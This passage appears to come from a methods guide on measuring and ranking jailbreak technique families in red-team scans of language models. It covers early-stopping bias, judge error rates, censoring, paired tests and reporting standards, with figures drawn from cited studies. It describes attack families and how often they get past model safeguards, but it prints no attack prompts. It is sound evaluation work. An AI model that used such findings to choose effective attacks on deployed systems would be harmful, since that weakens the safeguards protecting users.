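They may also include results from earlier scans. Microsoft's *pyrit analytics* describes a function that retrieves stored results for a technique and target from every run, unless the caller narrows the search. The revised selector has a similar all-runs setting, which could make a new scan favour one technique before its first objective. In that case, someone who has only the latest log can't reconstruct the probabilities. Having the tool save them during the scan is much easier.

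Even if the tool records every selection probability, weighting by them can't correct the estimates from later steps. Once A has succeeded on an objective, B has no chance of running there, so there are no B results to weight. To estimate B's stand-alone success rate, the analyst should use only the first technique tried on each objective or continue some runs after a success.

### Reserving a random slice

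A simpler solution is to keep part of the scan out of the tool's control. Before the scan starts, the team reserves a random sample of the objectives and randomly assigns an equal number to each technique. The team tries the assigned technique first on each reserved objective and calculates stand-alone rates from those first tries alone. The tool chooses techniques for all the other objectives.

Suppose a team has 1,000 objectives and ten techniques, and reserves 200 of the objectives. Each technique gets 20 reserved objectives, so an estimate of a true 30% rate has a standard error of about ten points. If the tool controlled all 1,000 objectives, the weighted estimate for a technique other than the favourite would have a standard error of 12 points, or ten with a perfect prediction. For these techniques, the estimate from the reserved objectives is therefore at least as precise, and it doesn't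 require weights or selection probabilities. Reserving 400 objectives would reduce the standard error to about seven points.

An epsilon of 0.2 already produces about 200 random first picks in a scan of this size. If the tool recorded which picks were random, an analyst could use them like a reserved slice, again leaving out the start of the scan. But the team would have less control over how many tries each technique got.

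Reserving a slice causes the team to miss few extra vulnerabilities, because if the assigned technique fails, the tool can take over and try others on the same objective. The tool can also learn from the slice's results, since the team has already decided which technique goes first on each reserved objective. If the tool counts only the first tries, it gets a fair initial ranking of the techniques. Adding the tool's other results to the estimates from the slice would bring back the bias.

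In PyRIT, the team can run a separate scan for each technique's share of the slice, using the tool's setting to allow only that technique and limiting each objective to one try. The team can then run the adaptive scenario on the remaining objectives and on any reserved ones where the first try failed.

The team should draw the slice at random instead of taking the first objectives on the list. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) looked for an order of examples that would mislead a simple selector, which tested every technique on a small first batch. They found such an order easily.

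A small scan may have too few objectives for a useful slice. If the team reserved 40 of the 100 objectives in the running example and gave 20 each to A and B, the estimated gap between their success rates would have a standard error of 15 points, larger than the true gap of ten. Running both techniques on all 40, even after a success, would reduce the standard error to about seven points but would take 80 tries.

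## Runs that end for the wrong reason

A scan that stops at the first success uses the judge's verdicts to decide when to stop working on an objective. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the scan records a false success for that technique and never tries the remaining techniques on that objective. In a full grid, the same mistake would affect only one cell.

### What a false success costs

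A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of failed tries that it counts as successes. Suppose this rate is 10% and the scan allows three tries per objective. On an objective that no technique can win, the chance that the scan records a win anyway is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1%

The first technique gets 10 points of false credit, the second 9 and the third 8.1. Techniques tried earlier therefore get more false credit as well as more real credit.

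In the invented scan with A first, such a judge would count seven of A's 70 failures as successes, raising A's wins from 30 to 37. B would then not run on those seven objectives. On average, two of them are easy, and B would have won 1.6 of them. On the other 63, B would have 14.4 real wins and 4.9 false ones. The log would contain 56 wins instead of 46, and about one in five would be false.

A technique's false-positive rate per try also depends on how many responses the judge reads. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses, independently, a technique that collects one response has a 1% chance of a false success, while one that collects 96 has a 62% chance. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem in an attack that draws up to 10,000 responses per request. On one small model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared,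 but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. They advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

The judge's *true-positive rate*, or *recall*, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that links the recorded success rate to the true one:

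recorded rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are the same for A and B, and both techniques run on every objective, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, A's recorded success rate is 34% and B's is 42%. B still leads, but by eight points instead of ten.

The ranking can change if the error rates differ between the techniques. Suppose the TPR is 90% for both, but the FPR is 25% on A's responses and 5% on B's. A now scores 44.5% and B scores 39%.

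A judge that is equally accurate on both techniques can still bias the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. The same could happen with two techniques if, for instance, attacks that add strings of nonsense characters produce more garbled responses, which some judges wrongly flag.

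A team that has measured both error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A, this gives (44.5 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 30%, and for B it gives 40%. The correction works for a full grid or for the first try on each objective. It can't fully correct the estimates for later steps, because false successes have already removed some objectives from them.

False successes distort the estimated success rate most when real successes are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judging methods with human labels on two sets of responses. The best method had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. If a technique truly succeeds on three of 100 objectives, a rate of 5.8% adds between five and six false successes. The rate may be lower for a target that mostly gives plain refusals, since these are easier to judge.

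A method can also have this problem when its overall accuracy is high. One of the methods matched human judgments on 85.5% of 330 responses, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes, which implies that about 30 of its 85 recorded successes were false.

### Flags that AI4I's panel rejected

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study for AI4I, shows how much techniques can differ. During each attack, a fast scorer rated the target's responses and determined when the attack stopped. A panel of five models from different companies then reviewed everything the scorer had flagged, and a success counted only if at least four agreed.

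Against Opus 4.8, the panel upheld 54.4% of the flags for tree search and 55.2% for persuasion. It upheld only 15.5% for a third family, *iterative refinement*, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's refusals. The number of flags in the table is the number of confirmed successes divided by the share upheld.

| Target and family | Requests attacked | Flagged by the scorer | Confirmed by the panel |
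|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, iterative refinement | 4,346 | about 2,150 (49%) | 333 (7.7%) |
| Opus 4.8, tree search | 7,826 | about 1,225 (16%) | 667 (8.5%) |
| Opus 4.8, persuasion | 7,826 | about 425 (5%) | 235 (3.0%) |
| Fable 5.1, tree search | 7,826 | about 730 (9.3%) | 685 (8.8%) |
| Fable 5.1, persuasion | 7,826 | about 830 (10.6%) | 597 (7.6%) |

The scorer's flags make iterative refinement look three times as effective as tree search against Opus 4.8, but tree search is slightly ahead after the panel's review. This comparison is approximate because iterative refinement covered only part of the request list. On Fable 5.1, the review also reverses the order of persuasion and tree search.

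If the panel is right, the scorer's false-positive rate against Opus 4.8 was about 45% for iterative refinement, 8% for tree search and 2.5% for persuasion. The number of responses scored may explain much of the difference. Iterative refinement could run for 12 rounds in eight parallel streams, which gave the scorer up to 96 responses to judge. With a false-positive rate of 0.6% per response, the chance of at least one false positive in 96 independent responses would be about 45%.

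Franco ran each family separately. If a scan across families had started with iterative refinement and relied on the scorer, it would have closed 2,150 objectives, nearly half of the total, after the first technique. About 1,800 of those closures would have been wrong. Even in the actual study, a success flagged wrongly could end a try before a real success, so the confirmed rate for iterative refinement may be too low.

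Some of the rejected flags may be real successes by a looser standard. One of the five judges upheld only 20% of the flags it saw, while the other four upheld between 58% and 67%. The standard also affects which model looks weaker. If one vote is enough, tree search and persuasion together succeed on 10.4% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.9% against Fable 5.1. If four votes are required, the rates are 5.8% and 8.2%.

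### Changing the judge in garak

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models. They scored the same responses with garak's default judges, which mostly look for keywords and patterns, and with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 as a referee for those 22 categories. It agreed with the default judges on 72% of responses and with Grok-4.1 on 89%, but the improvement varied greatly between techniques.

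| Attack category | Default judge agrees with the referee | Grok-4.1 agrees with the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Role play with a fixed persona | 66% | 92% |
| Text encoding | 72% | 74% |
| Tree search | 82% | 75% |

Replacing the default judge would make the score for role-play much more reliable, the score for text encoding only slightly more reliable, and the score for tree search less reliable. So if a team upgraded its judge and the ranking changed, it couldn't assume the new ranking was right.

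The referee also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 responses, its verdict differed from a human annotator's on 14. It counted ten failures as successes, four of them in text encoding, and four successes as failures. The annotator was one of the paper's authors. The sample is too small to give reliable error rates for individual techniques.

### Re-judging and reopening objectives

A team that keeps full transcripts can repair most of the damage from false successes. It first re-judges every recorded success with a stricter judge or human readers, then reopens the objectives whose successes are overturned. For each one, the scan finishes the interrupted try if the technique had budget left, and otherwise moves on to the next technique.

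In the A-first scan with the 10% false-positive rate, re-judging reduces A's wins from 37 to 30 and B's from 19.3 to 14.4. Reopening the seven objectives that A falsely won gives B another 1.6 wins, for a total of 16. The team also has to re-judge B's new successes.

Excerpts aren't enough to judge whether an attack worked, because someone who reads only the opening of a response could mistake a success for a failure. Franco read a random sample of responses that Fable 5.1 gave to persuasion and that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, but typically went on to supply the harmful material.

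Storing the judge's score along with its verdict also helps. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a judge that gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1. By default, a score of 0.3 counts as a breach, though it means the target engaged only partially. Users can raise the threshold to 0.7 to count only substantial breaches. Each technique has a separate threshold for stopping early, so a try may stop at a score that the final report doesn't count as a success.

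If the team can no longer reach the same version of the target, it should treat a wrongly closed objective as censored at the false success. Reopening the objective would be better, because objectives on which the judge reports a false success may be unusual. Perhaps they produce more borderline responses, which could make them easier for B than the average objective.

In an adaptive scan, false successes also affect which techniques the tool chooses later. Re-judging corrects the results but can't change those choices. The weighted estimates from first picks still work if the tool saved its selection probabilities, because those are the probabilities it used.

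Adding more judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, so a panel doesn't replace human spot checks. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong by human judgment. Franco reports that one member of an earlier three-judge panel upheld at least 99% of flags, so a flag almost always needed only one more vote for a majority.

### Looking for missed successes

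Re-judging only the recorded successes can't find successes that the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses with human labels. The published figures for one small model imply that it flagged 50 responses, of which 47 were harmful, and missed another 223 harmful ones. Checking only the flagged responses would have shown that 94% of the flags were correct, but would not have revealed the misses. Larger models may miss far fewer.

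A missed success, unlike a false one, leaves the objective open, so the next technique may get credit for an objective that the first had already won. Suppose the judge misses a fifth of successes and records no false ones. In the A-first scan, A's recorded wins fall from 30 to 24, so B runs on 76 objectives instead of 70. B has 20.8 real wins, of which the judge counts 16.6. That count is slightly higher than it would be with a perfect judge, even though the judge misses B's successes as often as A's.

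To estimate how many successes the judge missed, people need to read a random sample of the apparent failures. If they read 19 of A's 76, they will find 1.5 missed successes on average. Each one counts as four because they read a quarter of the failures:

A's stand-alone rate = (24 + 1.5 ÷ 1/4) / 100 = 30%

Because the sample is so small, the judge could have missed successes in up to about 15% of the 76 apparent failures even if the readers found none among the 19. The team also needs a separate sample for each technique, because the judge may miss more of one technique's successes than another's.

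Having people check the apparent failures takes a lot of work because most are plain refusals. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only flagged responses for this reason. Reviewers can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the responses that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting each response to correct for the uneven sampling. The smaller share can't be zero, or some missed successes would have no chance of appearing in the sample.

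### Classifying the other endings

A run can also end without being judged a success. The analyst then has to decide whether to treat the ending as a failure, censoring or a competing event. The choice depends partly on what the scan is meant to measure.

| Ending | Usual treatment | When to treat it differently |
|---|---|---|
| The technique used up its own query budget | Failure | Censoring, if the question concerns a larger budget |
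| The scan ran out of money or reached its cap | Censoring for the techniques not yet tried | Competing event, if the limit is part of the attack being studied |
| The target, connection or judge crashed | Censoring, followed by a rerun | Failure, if the technique itself keeps causing the crash |
| The provider blocked the account | Competing event | Censoring, if the attacker could simply open a new account |
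| The attacking model refused to write the attack | Censoring, followed by a rerun with another attacking model | Failure, if the team is rating the tool as supplied |
| The target returned an empty reply | Failure, if a safety filter caused it | Censoring, if a technical fault caused it |

For a stand-alone rate, a censored try is simply a missing verdict, so the bounds described earlier apply.

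How a blocked account is treated can change B's estimated success rate. Suppose the provider blocks the account on 14 of the 70 objectives where A failed, before B can run. B runs on the other 56 and succeeds on an average of 12.8 if the blocks are unrelated to difficulty. Treating a block as a competing event gives B a cumulative incidence of 12.8%, which is what an attacker with one account per objective would achieve. Treating it as censoring gives 70% × 12.8/56, or 16%, which estimates what would happen without blocks. The 16% is unreliable if the provider is more likely to block an account after an especially dangerous request.

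Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the attack. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that before Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the security company 0DIN had found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on the model. Hall calls 11 a minimum, which is reasonable for a censored count, but also compares it with 91 for Opus 4.8 and presents the drop as a sign of progress. To make that comparison, we would need to know how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried on each model.

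A crash partway through a list can be just as misleading. In Franco's study, a routing bug stopped iterative refinement against Fable 5 after it had covered most of the first five harm categories and none of the last five. It had succeeded on 4.7% of the requests it attacked. A full run would have had at least as many successes, but its success rate could have been higher or lower, so 4.7% is not necessarily the lower bound Franco calls it. Tree search results suggest the rate would have been higher, since tree search succeeded against the same model on about 3.7% of requests in the first five categories and 6.5% in the last five. Running the requests in random order would have made the partial result more representative.

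When the attacking model refuses to write an attack, the target never receives one, so counting the refusal as a failure makes the target look more resistant. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded three such refusals in 15 conversations, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were about 40 rounds against that model, so the effect was probably small. But in preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. With an attacking model like that, refusals would lower the score for persuasion much more than the score for a text-encoding technique that doesn't need an attacking model.

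Software can also record errors as evidence of safety. Strands Agents leaves broken attempts out of the success rate, but the field that shows whether the target "passed" is always true for them. Counting passes from that field would therefore count every broken attempt as a successful defence. According to the documentation, users should read a separate status field instead.

### Empty replies and different sets of objectives

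Empty replies are harder to classify because the log may not record their cause. Franco received non-empty replies to 91.0% of tree search and persuasion attempts against Opus 4.8, 76.4% against Fable 5.1 and 56.1% against Fable 5. The study therefore reports success rates for all attempts and for answered attempts alone.

| Target | Tree search, all attempts | Tree search, answered only | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, answered only |
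|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 looks much more resistant to tree search than Opus 4.8 when all attempts are counted, but the two are almost equally resistant on the attempts they answered. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage comes largely from replying less often. That fits the figures, but it doesn't show that the two models would be equally vulnerable on the same requests.

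Suppose one model replies to all 100 objectives, and tree search succeeds on ten. A second model is identical except for a filter that blanks its replies to 44 objectives, including five of those ten. Tree search now succeeds on five of the 56 answered objectives, or 8.9%. Counting only answered objectives makes the models look nearly equal, although the filter prevented half of the successes. If the filter had blanked only objectives that the first model would have refused, tree search would still succeed on ten of 56, or 18%. The second model would then look almost twice as vulnerable, even though the attack succeeded on exactly the same objectives for both models.

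In both cases, the answered objectives aren't a random sample, and they differ between models because they depend on each model's behaviour. The comparison between techniques has the same problem. Franco's rates imply that Fable 5.1 replied to about 73% of tree search attempts and 80% of persuasion attempts. Restricting the comparison to answered attempts widens tree search's lead from 1.1 points to 2.6.

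If the team treats empty replies as unknown, Fable 5's rate for tree search could be anywhere from 5% to more than 50%, which is too wide a range. The team should therefore save the provider's error codes and stop reasons with every reply, so it can tell a safety filter from an outage. If it still wants to compare two models on answered attempts, it should at least use only the objectives both models answered.

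## How precise and how general a ranking of families is

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and the team classifies every ending correctly, the weaker family can rank higher by chance. In a full grid on the 100 invented objectives, B leads A by ten points on average, with a standard error of 4.6 points. A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 1 to 19 points. B is probably better than A, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

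### Resampling whole objectives

A simple formula gives the standard error for a full grid. For more complicated designs, such as those with weights, a *bootstrap* is easier. The team draws 100 objectives at random from its list of 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn objective keeps all its tries. The team recalculates the gap on this new list, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

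Resampling individual tries is a common mistake. It understates the standard error because ten failures on one hard objective give little more information than one failure does. Suppose A runs ten times on each of the 100 objectives and succeeds on 300 of the 1,000 tries. Treating the tries as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 3.2.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for this:

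effective number of tries = number of tries / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of tries per objective and ρ is the correlation between results on the same objective. In the example, ρ is 0.43, so the 1,000 tries give about as much information as 206 independent ones.

Objectives can also be related to each other. The 176 objectives in *Helpful to a Fault* are rewordings of 44 tasks, so an analyst should resample whole tasks, keeping each task's rewordings together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. This adjustment can change conclusions. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, two of ten differences in jailbreak detection were no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for related prompts.

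Resampling objectives doesn't account for uncertainty about the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions add error that the usual calculation leaves out. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding objectives narrows the reported interval without reducing this error.

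### Paired tests on objectives that both families met

A paired test uses only the objectives that exactly one technique won. In PyRIT's seven-objective run, role play alone won five and context compliance alone won one. If the techniques were equally strong, each of these six wins would be equally likely to go to either, like six tosses of a coin. Of the 64 possible sequences, one gives role play all six wins and six give it five. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction as well, the probability is

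*p* = 2 × (1 + 6) / 64 = 0.22

This is the exact version of *McNemar's test*. Two equally strong techniques would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time, so the run is weak evidence that role play is stronger. Another reason for caution is that whichever technique ran second got every win in that run.

With six such objectives, only a 6–0 split gives a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with five, no split does. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, reports a 10–7 split between two systems, for which *p* is 0.63. It notes that with 17 cases, the split would have had to be at least 13–4 to meet the threshold, and concludes only that the systems don't differ grossly. A high *p*-value isn't evidence that two techniques are equally good.

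On the full grid of invented objectives, the expected split is 16–6 in B's favour. An exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold, although the approximate interval of 1 to 19 points just excludes zero. It would be unwise to base a decision on which side of the threshold such a close result falls.

The paired test fails on an ordinary log with early stopping. In the A-first scan, both techniques ran on 70 objectives, and A had failed on all of them. B won 16 and A won none, so the test favours B with a *p*-value of 0.00003. In the B-first scan, the same test favours A, with six wins to none and a *p*-value of 0.03. It will always favour whichever technique ran second. The test is valid only if both techniques were set to run regardless of the first result.

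### Comparing many pairs

Ten families make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally strong and the team tested each pair at the 5% level, it would find about two false differences on average. The Bonferroni threshold for 45 tests is 0.0011, and an exact paired test can meet it only with at least an 11–0 split.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The Python library *evalci* applies it to every pair, including those that a report wouldn't mention. Including every pair matters because the largest of 45 gaps is likely to look impressive even if nobody set out to test the other 44.

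*evalci* reanalysed the scores of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, the largest being 1.3 points. The reanalysis used only total scores, and a paired test on individual questions might have separated more of the models. Red-team scans usually have far fewer objectives than this exam had questions, so their rankings are likely to contain more statistical ties.

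A team can run fewer tests by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Comparing nine new families with the one it already uses takes nine tests, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

### When a family never succeeds

Suppose that earlier techniques win 40 of 100 objectives, and a last family runs on the other 60 without success. Its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If it has a chance *p* of winning each objective, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

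(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The *rule of three* approximates the upper limit by dividing three by the number of tries, which here gives 5%. Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57% for no successes in 520 tries.

The 4.9% applies only to objectives on which the earlier techniques had failed, so it limits the family's added success rate to 2.9% of the full list. It doesn't limit the family's success rate on the other 40 objectives, where it never ran. If it would have succeeded on all 40, its stand-alone rate could be as high as 43%, so a family with no recorded successes could still be the strongest in the suite.

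Kaur also shows that a record with no successes is weak evidence about low success rates. A team testing whether a technique succeeds on 1% of objectives or only 0.5% needs 138 failures in a row to double the odds in favor of the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it needs 1,386. Sixty failures do little to rule out a rate of 1%, because a technique with that rate would fail 60 times in a row more than half the time.

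When an attack adapts to the target's replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because its messages aren't independent. Sixty tries of an iterative technique therefore count as 60 trials, even if each try involves dozens of messages.

A family may also have no successes because its software is broken. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. If the technique fails on that model too, its failures against the real target are no evidence that the target is resistant.

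### What counts as one family

A family's score depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per request. The AI4I study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, also tested a static family of six fixed ways to disguise a request, such as encodings and standard framings. Against Opus 4.8, this family had 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. But the study ran all six variants on each of its 7,826 requests and counted each variant as a separate attempt. If all 80 successes were on different requests, the family succeeded on 1.0% of requests. If they overlapped as much as the totals for each harm category allow, it succeeded on 17 requests, or 0.2%.

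For tree search, by contrast, the study counted everything the search did on a request as one attempt. Its 8.5% success rate is therefore a share of requests, and comparing it with the static family's 0.17% of attempts makes tree search look 50 times as successful. If both were measured by the share of requests that succeeded, the ratio could be as low as eight. Against Fable 5, persuasion succeeded on 0.42% of requests and the static family on 0.04% of attempts, a nearly twelvefold gap that could be only twofold if both were measured by request. The static family is still the weakest against both models, so the choice of unit affects the size of the gap more than the order.

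The order of families can also change with how a team combines each family's variants. The team can average their success rates, report the best one, or count an objective as achieved if any variant succeeds. Maple and colleagues report all three figures for two families on Mistral-7B, using 100 requests. The families are the iterative attack, with three templates at three rounds each, and the attack that teaches the target a code, with 36 settings.

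| Family | Average variant | Best variant | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack, 3 templates | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| Code attack, all 36 settings | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Code attack, 30 settings that change letters | 6% | 28% | at least 42% |

The iterative attack is far ahead on the average, but the code attack leads on the other two measures. The average applies to an attacker who picks a variant at random, the best-variant figure to one who already knows which variant works best, and the last column to one who tries them all. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three.

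A family with more variants has more chances to win an objective. If each variant independently had a 5% chance on every objective, a family with three variants would win 14% of objectives and one with 36 would win 84%. A team could compare the two real families more fairly by using the same number of variants from each. Three randomly chosen settings of the code attack would together win at most 3 × 16%, or 48%, of objectives on average. The three iterative templates won 88%, so the iterative attack is ahead again.

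Testing more variants also inflates the best score by luck, so a team should choose the best variant on half of the objectives and measure its success on the other half.

The average has the opposite weakness, because adding useless variants lowers it without making the family any less dangerous. It also depends on which variants are counted as part of the family. By the paper's definition, the most successful of the code attack's six levels leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't encode the request. When the six settings at that level are excluded, as in the last row of the table, the family's best score falls from 81% to 28%, so the 81% doesn't measure how well text encoding works.

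### How settings change success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. A follow-up on one of the models, Vicuna-7B, changed how two attacks used their attempts. One attack puts the request inside a fictional scenario, and the other repeatedly rewrites it.

| Attack | Original settings | Success rate | Revised settings | Success rate |
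|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original settings and trailed by 50 points under the revised ones. The revised settings allow each attack up to five candidate responses per request, though rewriting still needs extra calls to write and check its prompts. The experiment changed both the number of rewriting searches and the number of responses, so its results can't separate their effects.

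The study doesn't claim that these differences are statistically significant, but its totals allow a worst-case test. The *p*-value is highest if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, and even then it would be about 0.03 for the original settings and 0.0001 for the revised ones. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although only the second gap would remain significant after correcting for all 28 pairs of attacks.

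The best attack also depended on the target. When a language model judged the responses, persuasion succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna but on only 22% against Llama 2 and 36% against Qwen3. The fictional scenario was the most successful attack on Llama 2 and Qwen3. The attacks had different budgets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but a single ranking would be wrong for at least one target.

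### Whether a ranking carries over to another model

A confidence interval based on resampled objectives shows how the ranking might change with other objectives of the same kind. Executive Gov reports that guidance from the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. Neither the interval nor NIST's distinction covers a change of target.

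Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a new target matters even when its developer changes almost nothing. They used three base models trained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in the random seed for their initial values and the order of the data. They then safety-trained each base model in two separate runs, using the same examples in a different order. This produced 150 models, on which they compared 91 attack templates.

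| Result on one model | Same base model, safety training repeated | New base model, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Best template is still the best | 67% of pairs | 27% of pairs |
| Lead of 10–20 points reverses | 2.2% of the time | 25.3% of the time |
| Lead of more than 20 points reverses | 0.05% of the time | 8.9% of the time |

A lead like B's ten points over A could therefore be real on one model and still reverse on a very similar one. Testing more objectives on the first model would narrow the interval but wouldn't reveal the reversal. To make a general claim about families, a team needs to test several target models and should treat each one as a single observation of the ranking.

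The models had only one billion parameters, and leading models may behave differently. Each template had only five to 24 prompts, so some changes at the top of the ranking are noise. But noise affects both columns of the table, and the difference between them is large. The result matters more when a developer releases a new version, as the persuasion results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 show, than when a team only wants to protect the model it tested.

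### What a published comparison must state

Readers can check a comparison only if they know how the team produced it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. General guidance may not help, since the best-practice document NAAIMES (2026) excludes red-team testing. The list below draws on recommendations from Kaur, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and Chouldechova and colleagues, and adds items needed for scans that stop early.

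| What to state | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Order of techniques, stopping rule and cap on tries | A family ranks higher only because it went first |
| Tries, wins and failures for each family at each step | A rate covers only the objectives that other families left |
| Selection probabilities, if a tool chose the techniques | The tool's favourite got most of the easy objectives |
| Whether a rate counts responses, tries or objectives | A family with six variants has its rate divided by six |
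| Every variant tested, with its own result | A family scores higher because it has more variants |
| Limits on responses and queries, and the model calls used | One family had more chances per objective |
| Results for plain requests with the same number of responses | Repetition explains the success, not the technique |
| Judge, success threshold and error rates for each family | False successes favour one family |
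| Reason each try ended | Crashes or empty replies count as failed attacks |
| Interval for each gap, and the number of pairs tested | A lucky lead was the largest of many |
| A positive control for any family with no successes | The attack was broken |
| Target version, settings and dates | An update during the scan changed the results, or a ranking from one model passes for a general one |

The most useful addition is a file with one row per objective and one column per technique, marking each result as a success, a failure or missing. Readers can use it to calculate the overlap, run the paired tests and find the bounds. The file doesn't need to contain prompts or harmful responses. Chang and colleagues released the judge's labels for each prompt, identifying the prompts only by number and source, and withheld the responses.
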